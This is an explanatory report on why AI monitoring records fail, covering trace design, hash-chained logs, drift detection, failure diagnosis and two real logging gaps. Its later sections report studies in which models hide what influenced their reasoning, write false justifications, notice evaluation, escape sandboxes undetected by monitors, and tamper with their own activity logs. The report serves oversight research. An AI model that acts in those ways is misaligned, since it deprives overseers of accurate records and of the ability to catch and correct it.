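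Groves recommends inspecting the raw output and checking it with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares fields with the official list. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the tracing code, Weaver checks its output and engineers review the result. Weaver's check can catch a misnamed field, but it cannot show whether the model version recorded in a correctly named field is the one that ran.

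### What an AI trace must carry

A trace of the contract's deletion, recorded with default settings, would show that the agent called a deletion tool and how long the call took, but not which file it deleted. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the software leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns on their recording, because they may contain sensitive data. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao also notes that the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems without specifying which records would settle a given claim.

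A trace also needs to record the version of everything that shaped the response. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe a product whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the search index, tighten a safety filter and edit the system prompt. Response times and error rates stay normal. Without version tags on the responses, the team cannot tell which change made the answers worse. Cesarano and Monperrus want serving software to tag each response, as it is served, with the model, prompt template, search index, filter configuration and generation settings, and say that mainstream serving software does not yet do this. The table adds the monitoring system's own settings to this list.

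| What the trace should carry | What an analyst cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, as exactly as the provider reveals it | Whether behaviour changed because the model did |
| Prompt version and generation settings | Whether someone had edited the agent's instructions or made its answers more random |
| Tool versions and the arguments of each call | What "delete" did at the time, and to which file |
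| Configuration of filters, search indexes and approval steps | Whether a safeguard was on, and with what rules |
| Classifier version, its threshold and whether it ran | Whether the absence of a flag means harmless or unscored |
| Sampling rule | How many sessions each stored trace represents |
| Synchronised time | The order of events on different machines |
| The person or grant that authorised the action | Whether the agent had permission |

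An unrecorded change in the sampling rate can create a false trend. If the company stores a random 10% of its traces and an engineer cuts this to 5%, the number of stored wrongful deletions will fall by about half even if the actual number stays the same. The company can correct for this if it records the sampling rate with each trace, by counting each trace from the first period as 10 sessions and each from the second as 20. OpenTelemetry also advises adding fields when a span begins, so that its sampler can use them. A rule to keep every session with a deletion cannot work at that point if the deletion has not happened yet.

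Time matters most when an investigator needs to know whether approval came before an action. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the approval server's clock ran five seconds fast, it would log the approval at 10:02:16, and the email would appear to have gone out before anyone approved it. A sample operation in OpenTelemetry's explanation of traces has an impossible end time, four hours after the end of the parent request that contains it, apparently because of a typing error in the hour.

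*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance favours writing the record at the time of the event over reconstructing it when the work finishes. For example, if a classifier's version tag isn't recorded when it scores a session, an analyst who looks up the version a week later will find the current one, which may not be the one that scored the session.

### A fall in flags caused by missing scores

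Suppose the company's classifier flagged 2,000 of 200,000 sessions in one week, or 1.0%. The next week also has 200,000 sessions but only 800 flags, so the dashboard shows 0.4%. The team has just rewritten the agent's instructions to make it more careful with files, so the drop looks like an improvement.

An analyst follows the lineage of the 0.4% flag rate backward. The total came from a table of flags, and the flags came from a table of classifier scores, which has 80,000 rows for the week instead of 200,000. The traces of the other 120,000 sessions contain a span from a new service but none from the classifier. Engineers had moved those sessions to the new service, which never called the classifier. Of the 80,000 scored sessions, 800 had a flag, so the rate among them is still 1.0%.

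The dashboard wrongly treated sessions without a score as sessions without a flag. To prevent this, the company should record each session as flagged, scored but not flagged, or not scored. It should also divide the number of flags by the number of scored sessions and publish the share of sessions that were scored, which was 40% this week.

The corrected figure still does not show that behaviour stayed the same. The rate for all sessions could be anywhere from 0.4% to 60.4%, depending on how many of the 120,000 unscored sessions would have been flagged. The rate may also have risen among the customers whose sessions were scored. Suppose the new service took over the customers with large folders, who had previously accounted for 1,600 of the 2,000 weekly flags. The remaining customers would have had 400 flags in 80,000 sessions the week before, or 0.5%, and their rate would have doubled to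 1.0%. The analyst can check this by calculating the previous week's rate for the same customers.

If the company kept the contents of the unscored sessions, it can score them now with the same version of the classifier that scored the rest. This restores the count, but the flags arrive too late for anyone to stop a deletion. The analyst should also trace the missing scores forward to every other number that depends on them, such as a monthly safety summary or a comparison between customers.

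### Checks that reveal silent loss

The company found the missing scores because an analyst went looking for them. Automatic checks can find many such losses sooner, but each type of check misses some.

Sequence numbers reveal records lost between their source and the store. Each source numbers its records, so if record 4,190 follows record 4,187, two are missing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools an AI agent may use, numbers each decision, and its verification software reports any gap. If the store instead numbers records on arrival, a record lost on the way leaves no gap. Even when the source numbers them, the loss of the latest records shows only when a later one arrives. In the example with the new service, the classifier would have numbered its 80,000 scores without a gap, because it never received the other 120,000 sessions.

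A heartbeat is a small record that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the classifier sends one every minute, three minutes without one suggest a crash, even if nothing else happened. A heartbeat that includes the latest sequence number also makes it possible to detect when the last records in a series are missing. But heartbeats would not have helped with the new service, because the classifier was running normally on the sessions that reached it.

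The company can check the whole path from an action to the dashboard by planting test events. For example, it can have a test account's agent delete a marked file, then see whether a flag appears within 15 minutes. The test must enter through the same route as customers' sessions. If 60% of ordinary traffic now goes through the new service and the company routes five test sessions the same way, the chance that all five avoid that service is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Small random losses are much harder to catch this way. If 2% of records disappear at random, the company needs about 150 test events for a 95% chance of losing at least one.

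Tests run during quiet periods can also miss losses that occur only under heavy load. According to *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a post on a personal engineering blog, these losses are likely to be worst during the worst incidents. Test events should therefore run during busy periods too, and the company must exclude them from its published counts without causing the pipeline to handle them differently from real events.

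Reconciliation compares records from independent systems. It would have exposed the missing scores on the first day, because billing had 200,000 sessions and the classifier had only 80,000 scores. The row counts in OpenLineage events allow a similar comparison between one job's output and the next job's input. Matching individual records is better than matching totals, because ten missing records and ten duplicates cancel out in a total. The systems must be independent because two counters fed by the same queue would both miss any records the queue dropped.

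Zhao recommends comparing an agent's log of its external actions, in both directions, with a record that the agent does not write and in which every such action must appear. For emails, this could be the mail gateway's log. If a delivery in the gateway's log has no matching entry in the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. If an email in the agent's log has no matching delivery, the agent may have recorded something that did not happen. Comparing the logs cannot reveal an action that is missing from both.

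In a case Zhao constructed, a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery of one such email, but the approval server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. A second email was sent during an hour for which the firm lost the approval server's log while moving its storage, so nobody can tell whether it was approved. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence that it captured every relevant email and had approval for each. A missing record can therefore prevent a favourable conclusion, but it does not cancel a violation that other records establish.

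Alerts on falling volume need no second system. If the classifier normally produces about 2,000 flags a week, chance would typically move the count by around 45, and changes in real traffic would move it somewhat more. A fall to 800 is clearly unusual, but it could mean either safer behaviour or lost records. An alert on the number of scores would have pointed more directly to the fault.

The company should set such alerts separately for each type of event. If it stores ten million log entries a week, losing 120,000 scores lowers the total by only 1.2%. Even a separate alert is of little use for rare events. A type that occurs twice a week on average will be absent by chance in about one week in seven, so planted events are a better check.

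### Hash chains and append-only storage

Records that arrive safely can still change afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and its designers make it infeasible to find another text with the same code. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. *aiAuthZ* uses a common hash function, SHA-256, in roughly this way:

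1. The system gives the first entry a number and calculates its hash from the number, the contents and a fixed starting value.
2. The second entry includes the hash of the first. The system calculates the second hash from that value, the new number and the new contents.
3. Each later entry does the same, so the latest hash depends on every entry before it.
4. To verify the log, a program recalculates all the hashes from the start and reports the first one that does not match.

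Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and someone changes entry 500 from "file deleted" to "file moved". Entry 500 no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash, entry 501 still includes the old one. To hide the change, they must recalculate every hash from entry 500 to 10,000, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The chain therefore offers little protection against an administrator who can rewrite the whole log. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, acknowledges that a single administrator could control both its log and the software that verifies it. Removing entries from the end of a log is even easier than rewriting it. If a log of 10,000 entries is cut to the first 9,000, those entries still form a valid chain, so verification won't reveal the loss unless someone elsewhere knows how many there should be.

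The usual remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party at regular intervals. Anyone who later rewrites or shortens the log will produce a hash or count that does not match the outside copy. Entries are protected only once the hash covering them has been sent, so if the company sends it once a day, an administrator has up to a day to alter a new entry unnoticed.

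Append-only storage lets users add entries but not edit or delete them. It can hold the log itself or the outside copies of the hashes. The protection depends on who controls the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an organisation's own append-only log may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation that runs it.

A log can be preserved even if some of its contents are no longer readable. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries after a set period but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision. An auditor can still verify the whole chain, including the record that an erasure took place, but cannot read the erased details. If the customer with the missing contract complains after the period ends, the log may show that the system allowed a tool call but not which file it affected.

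A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded every event. If a classifier mislabels the lost contract as "duplicate removed", the chain preserves that label. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with copies on a blockchain, protects the events that reach the recorder and states that completeness is not one of its goals. In the example with the new service, verification would pass all 80,000 scores without detecting that the other 120,000 were never created. A company that describes its log as tamper-evident therefore still needs a separate reconciliation to support any claim that the log is complete.

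### Lineage across companies

All these designs work best when one organisation controls every system involved. The document company rents its model from a provider, so its lineage stops when it sends a request to the provider's servers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an often-quoted test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers had no public list of changes and no way to select the earlier version. A company in that position can restore its old prompts and filters, but not the model it tested them with.

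Tracing a fault forward across companies is just as difficult. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Developers had used this collection of five billion image-text pairs to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the data where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could identify the affected models automatically.

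One proposal is for companies to exchange signed attestations, which are statements that software can verify about where a model or dataset came from. A provider could sign a statement that it served one build of a model until 9 June and another from 10 June, without revealing how it trained either. A document company using the model could then compare the date of the change with its own flags.

In-toto and SLSA, two systems for tracking how developers build software, do not suit AI well. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that both assume each product has one parent and that repeating the build gives the same result. But a developer may merge several models into one, and training the same model twice produces different weights. Companies also have no agreed rules on what to attest, in how much detail and to whom. Many have reasons to disclose little, including trade secrets, restrictive data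 licences and fear of legal liability. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that contracts or regulation will eventually have to require some disclosures.

A signature establishes who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but the statement can still be false. In early 2026, attackers published a compromised release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting applications to AI models, through the project's own release system. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show how a compromised build system can produce malicious software with valid signatures. An outsider can sometimes detect such tampering in ordinary software by rebuilding the software from source and comparing the results. This check doesn't work for a trained model, because repeating the training without tampering would also produce a different result.

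Practitioners seem to think existing audit guidance does not cover outside suppliers well enough. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues drew 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners about them (*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 2026). Based on the responses, they added a requirement on external components and supply-chain dependencies. The survey measured opinions, and the researchers have not yet tested the requirements in real audits.

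A company can watch for the effects of hidden changes without the provider's cooperation. It can record the model name that the provider returns with each response and send the same test prompts every day, so that changes in customers' requests don't affect the results. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest tracking measures such as answer length and refusal rate, then comparing any shift with a log of known changes. If the answers shift by more than their usual variation on a day when the company changed nothing, the provider is the most likely cause, but the company cannot tell what the provider changed.

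## Experiments on missing, late and wrong monitoring data

A company can use reconciliation and planted test events to detect that it has lost records, but not to measure how much the loss has worsened its judgements. Researchers measure this by deliberately damaging the data or withholding part of it, then checking whether the monitoring still gives the right answer.

A faulty data source can lead to harm when it produces bad data, the data worsen a model's output, the monitor fails to detect this, and a person then makes a wrong decision. The 27 studies that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed cover these steps unevenly, with the best support for the step from bad data to worse output. In a simulation of aircraft hydraulics, a gradually drifting sensor cut the share of faults that the system caught from 91.1% to 78.3%, more than doubling the number it missed. In another experiment, researchers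 added noise to sensor readings, and a data-quality score fell as prediction error rose (a correlation of −0.95). Because that score was made up of data-quality measures, the result shows little beyond the fact that the score tracked error in this experiment.

The evidence for the later links is weaker. The claim that monitors with a corrupted baseline miss faults is still an inference. Only one of the 27 studies passed a warning about unfamiliar data to an operator, and none measured how operators understood such warnings or acted on them. The review also found little evidence about AI agents or large general-purpose models, so the experiments on those come from outside the review.

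### Judging performance without labels

A team that lacks labels for recent data often watches the inputs instead, and assumes that the model still works well if the inputs look the way they did when it worked well. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested how reliably software can detect a change in the inputs. They altered sets of images from two standard collections of small images, using changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing many examples of one class, and compared them statistically with unaltered sets.

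The best method overall ran the images through the image classifier and compared the scores the classifier gave to each of its ten classes, rather than comparing the images directly. It used a stricter threshold to account for the ten comparisons. The table gives the share of trials in which this method detected the change.

| Images available | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
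| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Changes that affected only some of the images were also harder to detect. When the researchers altered 10% of the images, the method detected the change in only 66% of trials, even with 10,000 images. If one customer in a thousand began sending the document company an unusual kind of folder, a test like this would probably miss it.

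Detecting a change does not show that it did any harm. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tried it on photographs from the other side. The detection method found the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The method also found a harmless difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

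Rabanser and colleagues needed labels to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. They picked the new images that looked least like the old ones, obtained correct labels for them and checked the classifier's answers. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. They acknowledged that the method assumes someone can label correctly on demand. They worked with independent images and left continuous streams of data, in which one hour resembles the next, to future research.

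Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the relationship between symptoms and outcomes. Patients' records look the same as before, but the model's predictions are wrong more often. Statisticians call this concept drift, and a test that uses only inputs cannot detect it.

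Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to run two separate tests. One checks whether the data have the same distribution before and after deployment. The other checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ, meaning M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the values of a measure such as accuracy before and after deployment. The second test measures what matters to patients, but it needs labels from after deployment, which may be late, expensive or unobtainable. Dolin and colleagues did not test this approach in an experiment, and their paper does not cover language models.

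Late labels can delay the detection of a drop in accuracy by months. Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients will return within 90 days, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 85% on 1 March. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 250 labelled patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If ten patients leave each day, the hospital has discharged 250 by 25 March, but the last of their labels becomes final only on 23 June. Checking accuracy on the labels available sooner would be misleading, because patients who return are labelled at once, while the rest are labelled only after 90 days. Dolin and colleagues mention a common substitute, readmission within 30 days. Using it would move the date up to 24 April, provided that errors on the 30-day outcome rise along with errors on the 90-day one.

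Other researchers try to estimate performance without labels. The simplest way is to average the model's confidence. If the model is 90% confident on average, and its confidence has matched its accuracy in the past, about 90% of its answers should be right. But confidence can stop matching accuracy when the data change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that a shift in the data amplifies the biases in a model's outputs, so estimates based on those outputs become less accurate just when a team needs them.

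*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares ways of estimating sensitivity (the share of problems caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). In one test on artificially altered photographs, assuming that the classifier's confidence was accurate gave an average error of about 40 percentage points. The best methods reduced this to 8.5 points, which is still enough to distort a count of flags that a company has adjusted for missed problems. If the company believes that its detector catches 80% of problems and the true figure is 71.5%, it will underestimate the number of problems by about 11%, assuming no false flags.

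Better estimators still depend on the kind of change that has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that most of them assume a stable relationship between inputs and correct answers, which rules out concept drift. It also notes that population changes and data faults can occur together. For example, the document company might gain a group of law firms as customers in the same week that an upgrade starts cutting off long file names. Both would change the inputs, but only the upgrade would require fixing the logging.

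A small number of true labels seems a better remedy than a more sophisticated estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-generated ones, and in one of its test cases a language model judges another's answers. The paper argues that methods using no labels can limit false alarms only by assuming that the deployed model's confidence is accurate. Nobody can check that assumption on new data without some labels.

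### Finding the cause of a failure in a trace

A company that knows an agent failed still has to work out where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, and language models then tried to identify both from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

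Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 of these failures and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and recorded everything each agent received. This let them remove parts of the record and measure what each part contributed.

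| What the diagnosing model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The missing inputs did more harm at the step level, probably because an agent's output can look wrong when the agent was only following bad information from an earlier agent. With the inputs, an investigator can see which agent introduced the error.

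Even with the full trace, the diagnosing model identified the right step in only 30% of cases. That is much better than guessing, since a typical run in two of the systems had 20 to 30 model calls, but few engineers would rely on it. The diagnosing model also had the correct answer to the original task, which a company rarely has for a customer's request. Without that answer, the score fell to 26%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised the score only from 30% to 33%. In one system, Magentic-One, the diagnosis was right for 52% of failures that began late in the run and 8% of those that began early.

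Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. In the first round of labelling, the experts' agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The definition of the decisive step is also debatable. Chen and colleagues define it as the step at which failure became inevitable, so if a later checker should have caught a mistake and did not, they blame the checker. Suppose the document agent mistakes the contract for a duplicate at step 3 and an automatic approval check lets the deletion through at step 9. Under this definition the decisive step is step 9, although the company would surely want to fix step 3 as well.

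In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) avoided such disputes by planting the faults themselves. In each of their 216 faulty runs, a group of software components has to update one record, such as a customer's order. One component passes on a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference and changes that record. A final check then reports a failure. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, received either the full trace or a reduced version.

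With the full trace, the models found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general-purpose format, they still recognised nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Instead, they almost always named the step that changed the wrong record, which was where the damage first showed.

Failures were detected almost perfectly in large part because the final check wrote its result in the trace. Usually no such check runs when an agent deletes the wrong contract, so these scores are not evidence that a sparse log would reveal the deletion.

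Zhu and Pu also removed seven kinds of information one at a time. Without the record of which reference a component had chosen, no model found the origin of any fault. This is partly a result of their design, because they made the faulty runs in pairs that become identical once that choice is hidden, so no method could be right about more than half of them. Removing the information that linked references to records also hurt every model, but by very different amounts. Removing the details of tool calls and their effects did not hurt four of the five models, and sometimes helped. More logging is therefore not always better for diagnosis, because extra detail about the damage can distract from its cause.

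The same five models, which scored up to 97% on planted faults, did far worse on real failures. On 218 of the TraceElephant runs, they found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases when the contents were visible and in none when they were hidden. These scores are not directly comparable with the 30% that Chen and colleagues reported, because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

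An automated diagnosis can also sound certain when the records are insufficient to support it. Zhu and Pu gave the models detailed traces that fitted two origins equally well and told them to say so when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before naming an origin lowered the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference to the other two. When the traces were sparse, no model made this mistake. The risk seems greatest when a trace looks complete but lacks the field needed to identify the origin.

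### How accurately models report their own reasoning

The most important field in a diagnosis is often the agent's reason for acting. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and companies keep this text in their traces. Unlike a mail server or database log, it comes from the system under investigation.

In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning accurately reports what influenced their answers. They added hints to exam questions. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reports the results in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.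 When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

However, a model can leave out a hint without misreporting its reasoning. Exame also describes a July 2026 reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the original test passed under other measures of accuracy. In these cases, an investigator who searches the reasoning for the word "hint" would find nothing, but one who reads it closely might notice that the argument is skewed toward a particular answer. According to both studies, a model's failure to mention a hint does not show that the hint had no influence.

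Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI measures this by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". This was very hard for models in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. An earlier model, told to avoid the term "XOR", noted that it had used the term and then used it four more times.

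Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports very different later results from OpenAI, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These passages are shorter than those behind the March figure, which makes the task easier, but the lengths were the same for all three models. The tests do not measure how often a model leaves things out without being told to.

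In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some weakened faster than the institute had expected.

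One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached only problems that would take about six. A trace can therefore contain every word a model wrote and still omit the thinking behind an action. Deciding to delete a file takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute problem. Financial Express reports that in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning and the record consisted only of tool calls.

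OpenAI researchers have begun to look for the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase models' control over what they do write. The study behind the March figures found that one form of reinforcement learning reduced this control, so the effect probably depends on the details of the training. Pachocki and colleagues call measures of both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would perform, but they expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable.

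The record may also change when a model believes someone is reading it. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them about a monitor. This makes it risky to assume that reasoning is as accurate in use as it was in a test. Exame cites an OpenAI study of six models that counted written suspicions of being tested. These appeared in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions examined. The gap could mean that models are less suspicious in ordinary work. It could also partly reflect suspicions they did not write down, which the study could not count.

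Whether a monitor should read a model's reasoning depends on the case. The institute tested a monitor that saw only the models' actions, in simulations where models tried to break out of a restricted environment. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

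Adding the reasoning does not always help. In another of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it saw the full reasoning as well. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led it to classify the actions as harmless, or the two related models may share blind spots. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. In other experiments, the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. OpenAI's agents have also tried to tamper with their own activity logs, and according to 凤凰网科技 their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases.

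These changes make flag counts harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misconduct flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often. If the flags depend on what a model writes, the monitor may instead have caught about half as large a share of Astra's misconduct. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same known violations in both models' records and comparing how many the monitor flags.

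## Cases in which monitoring records were never written

An organisation whose logging fails in ordinary use first has to discover the gap, unlike researchers who remove records in an experiment and know exactly what is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of gaps that lasted for months, including some detail on how the gaps began and how much of the missing data the company could rebuild.

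### OpenAI's audit logs

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models manage their accounts through its API Platform. The platform's audit log should record every administrative change, such as creating an API key (a credential that lets software use the account), inviting a colleague or changing a usage limit, along with who made the change and from where. If an intruder created a key, the customer's security team would look for it in this log.

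OpenAI traces the failure to November 2025, when it split one large service into several smaller ones. Each new service needed a particular setting to publish audit events. One service lacked it and dropped the audit events for every function that had moved there. The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of keys, users and projects. A customer who searched the log for new keys would have found none, even if someone had created them.

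OpenAI's alerts did not detect the problem because a second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring of audit-log publishing. The company also had no alert for a drop in the number of events.

The gap lasted about three months, until customers reported it. OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 19:04. Its systems had logged the failed attempts to write audit events, but no alert had drawn anyone's attention to them. Engineers found the cause after discovering those logs.

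Recovering the lost events was much harder than fixing the fault. OpenAI asked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for a detailed history of changes to its databases, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's internal copies of the changes were incomplete. On 22 February, OpenAI began rebuilding what it could from other stored data.

The rebuilt entries do not show the user or key responsible for each change, the IP address or the details of the connecting software, because OpenAI had not stored this information anywhere else. For six types of event, such as changes to a key or a project, OpenAI could recover only the latest change to each item. If an intruder had widened a key's permissions on 3 December, used the key for two days and then restored the original permissions, the rebuilt log would show only the second change, without identifying who made it.

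Counting entries would therefore overstate how complete the rebuilt log is. A customer could have an entry for every key created in December and still be unable to tell which keys a colleague had created.

OpenAI reports these changes since the incident:

- Failures to publish audit events now produce visible errors and error counts.
- A second monitoring system looks for unexpected drops in each type of event.
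- OpenAI is adding the details of who made a change to its database, as a second source for recovery.
- It has checked that the services that produce audit logs are logging correctly.

The third change may only partly address the most serious loss. If the database keeps only the current details of each item, it will show only the last person who changed a key.

OpenAI warned affected customers that some logs from the period may be incomplete, which could hamper investigations and compliance work. It suggested that they also consult their own identity and change-management logs, which helps only customers who kept such logs at the time.

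### Anthropic's classifier gap

Anthropic uses real-time classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed these classifiers alongside offline monitoring and described how it would keep checking that the safeguards were sufficient. A harmful request should have led to a blocked answer and a flag that reviewers could examine.

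Contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers on what the company calls human feedback platforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the biological classifiers had not protected these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Two press accounts, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, both report about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges over 11 months.

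This happened because a marker on the traffic, intended only for internal use, switched off both blocking and logging. If logging had stayed on, flags from the contractors' conversations would have reached reviewers, who might have asked why nothing had blocked those conversations. The blog commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping blocking and logging separate, so that turning off a safeguard never turns off the record of what it would have caught.

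Anthropic discovered the gap some time after February 2026, when it issued its previous risk report. Neither press account identifies who noticed it. In April an outsider had told the company about another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. That tip may have prompted a wider check, but neither account links it to the discovery of the gap. Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then it had been open for several weeks.

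Anthropic's February report, published while the classifier gap was still open, listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now acknowledges that it did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and has changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

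Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them for what the classifiers should have flagged. But any dangerous answer had already reached the user, so it was too late to block it.

### What the later scan can establish

Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, look for harmful biological content in every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, many of them from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers.

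| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number that staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Other red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, picked at random |
| All other use | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though they identified a handful of conversations with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

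The finding is strongest for the 62 transcripts that staff read in full. With no concerning transcripts in a random sample of 30, the 378 from red-teaming could still include up to about 35, at 95% confidence. The red-teaming transcripts are also the hardest to judge, because red-teamers make harmful requests as part of their job, so a reviewer has to work out the person's motive. The Next Web reports that many of the vendors that vetted contractors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Such a person could probably have found work as a red-teamer before April 2026.

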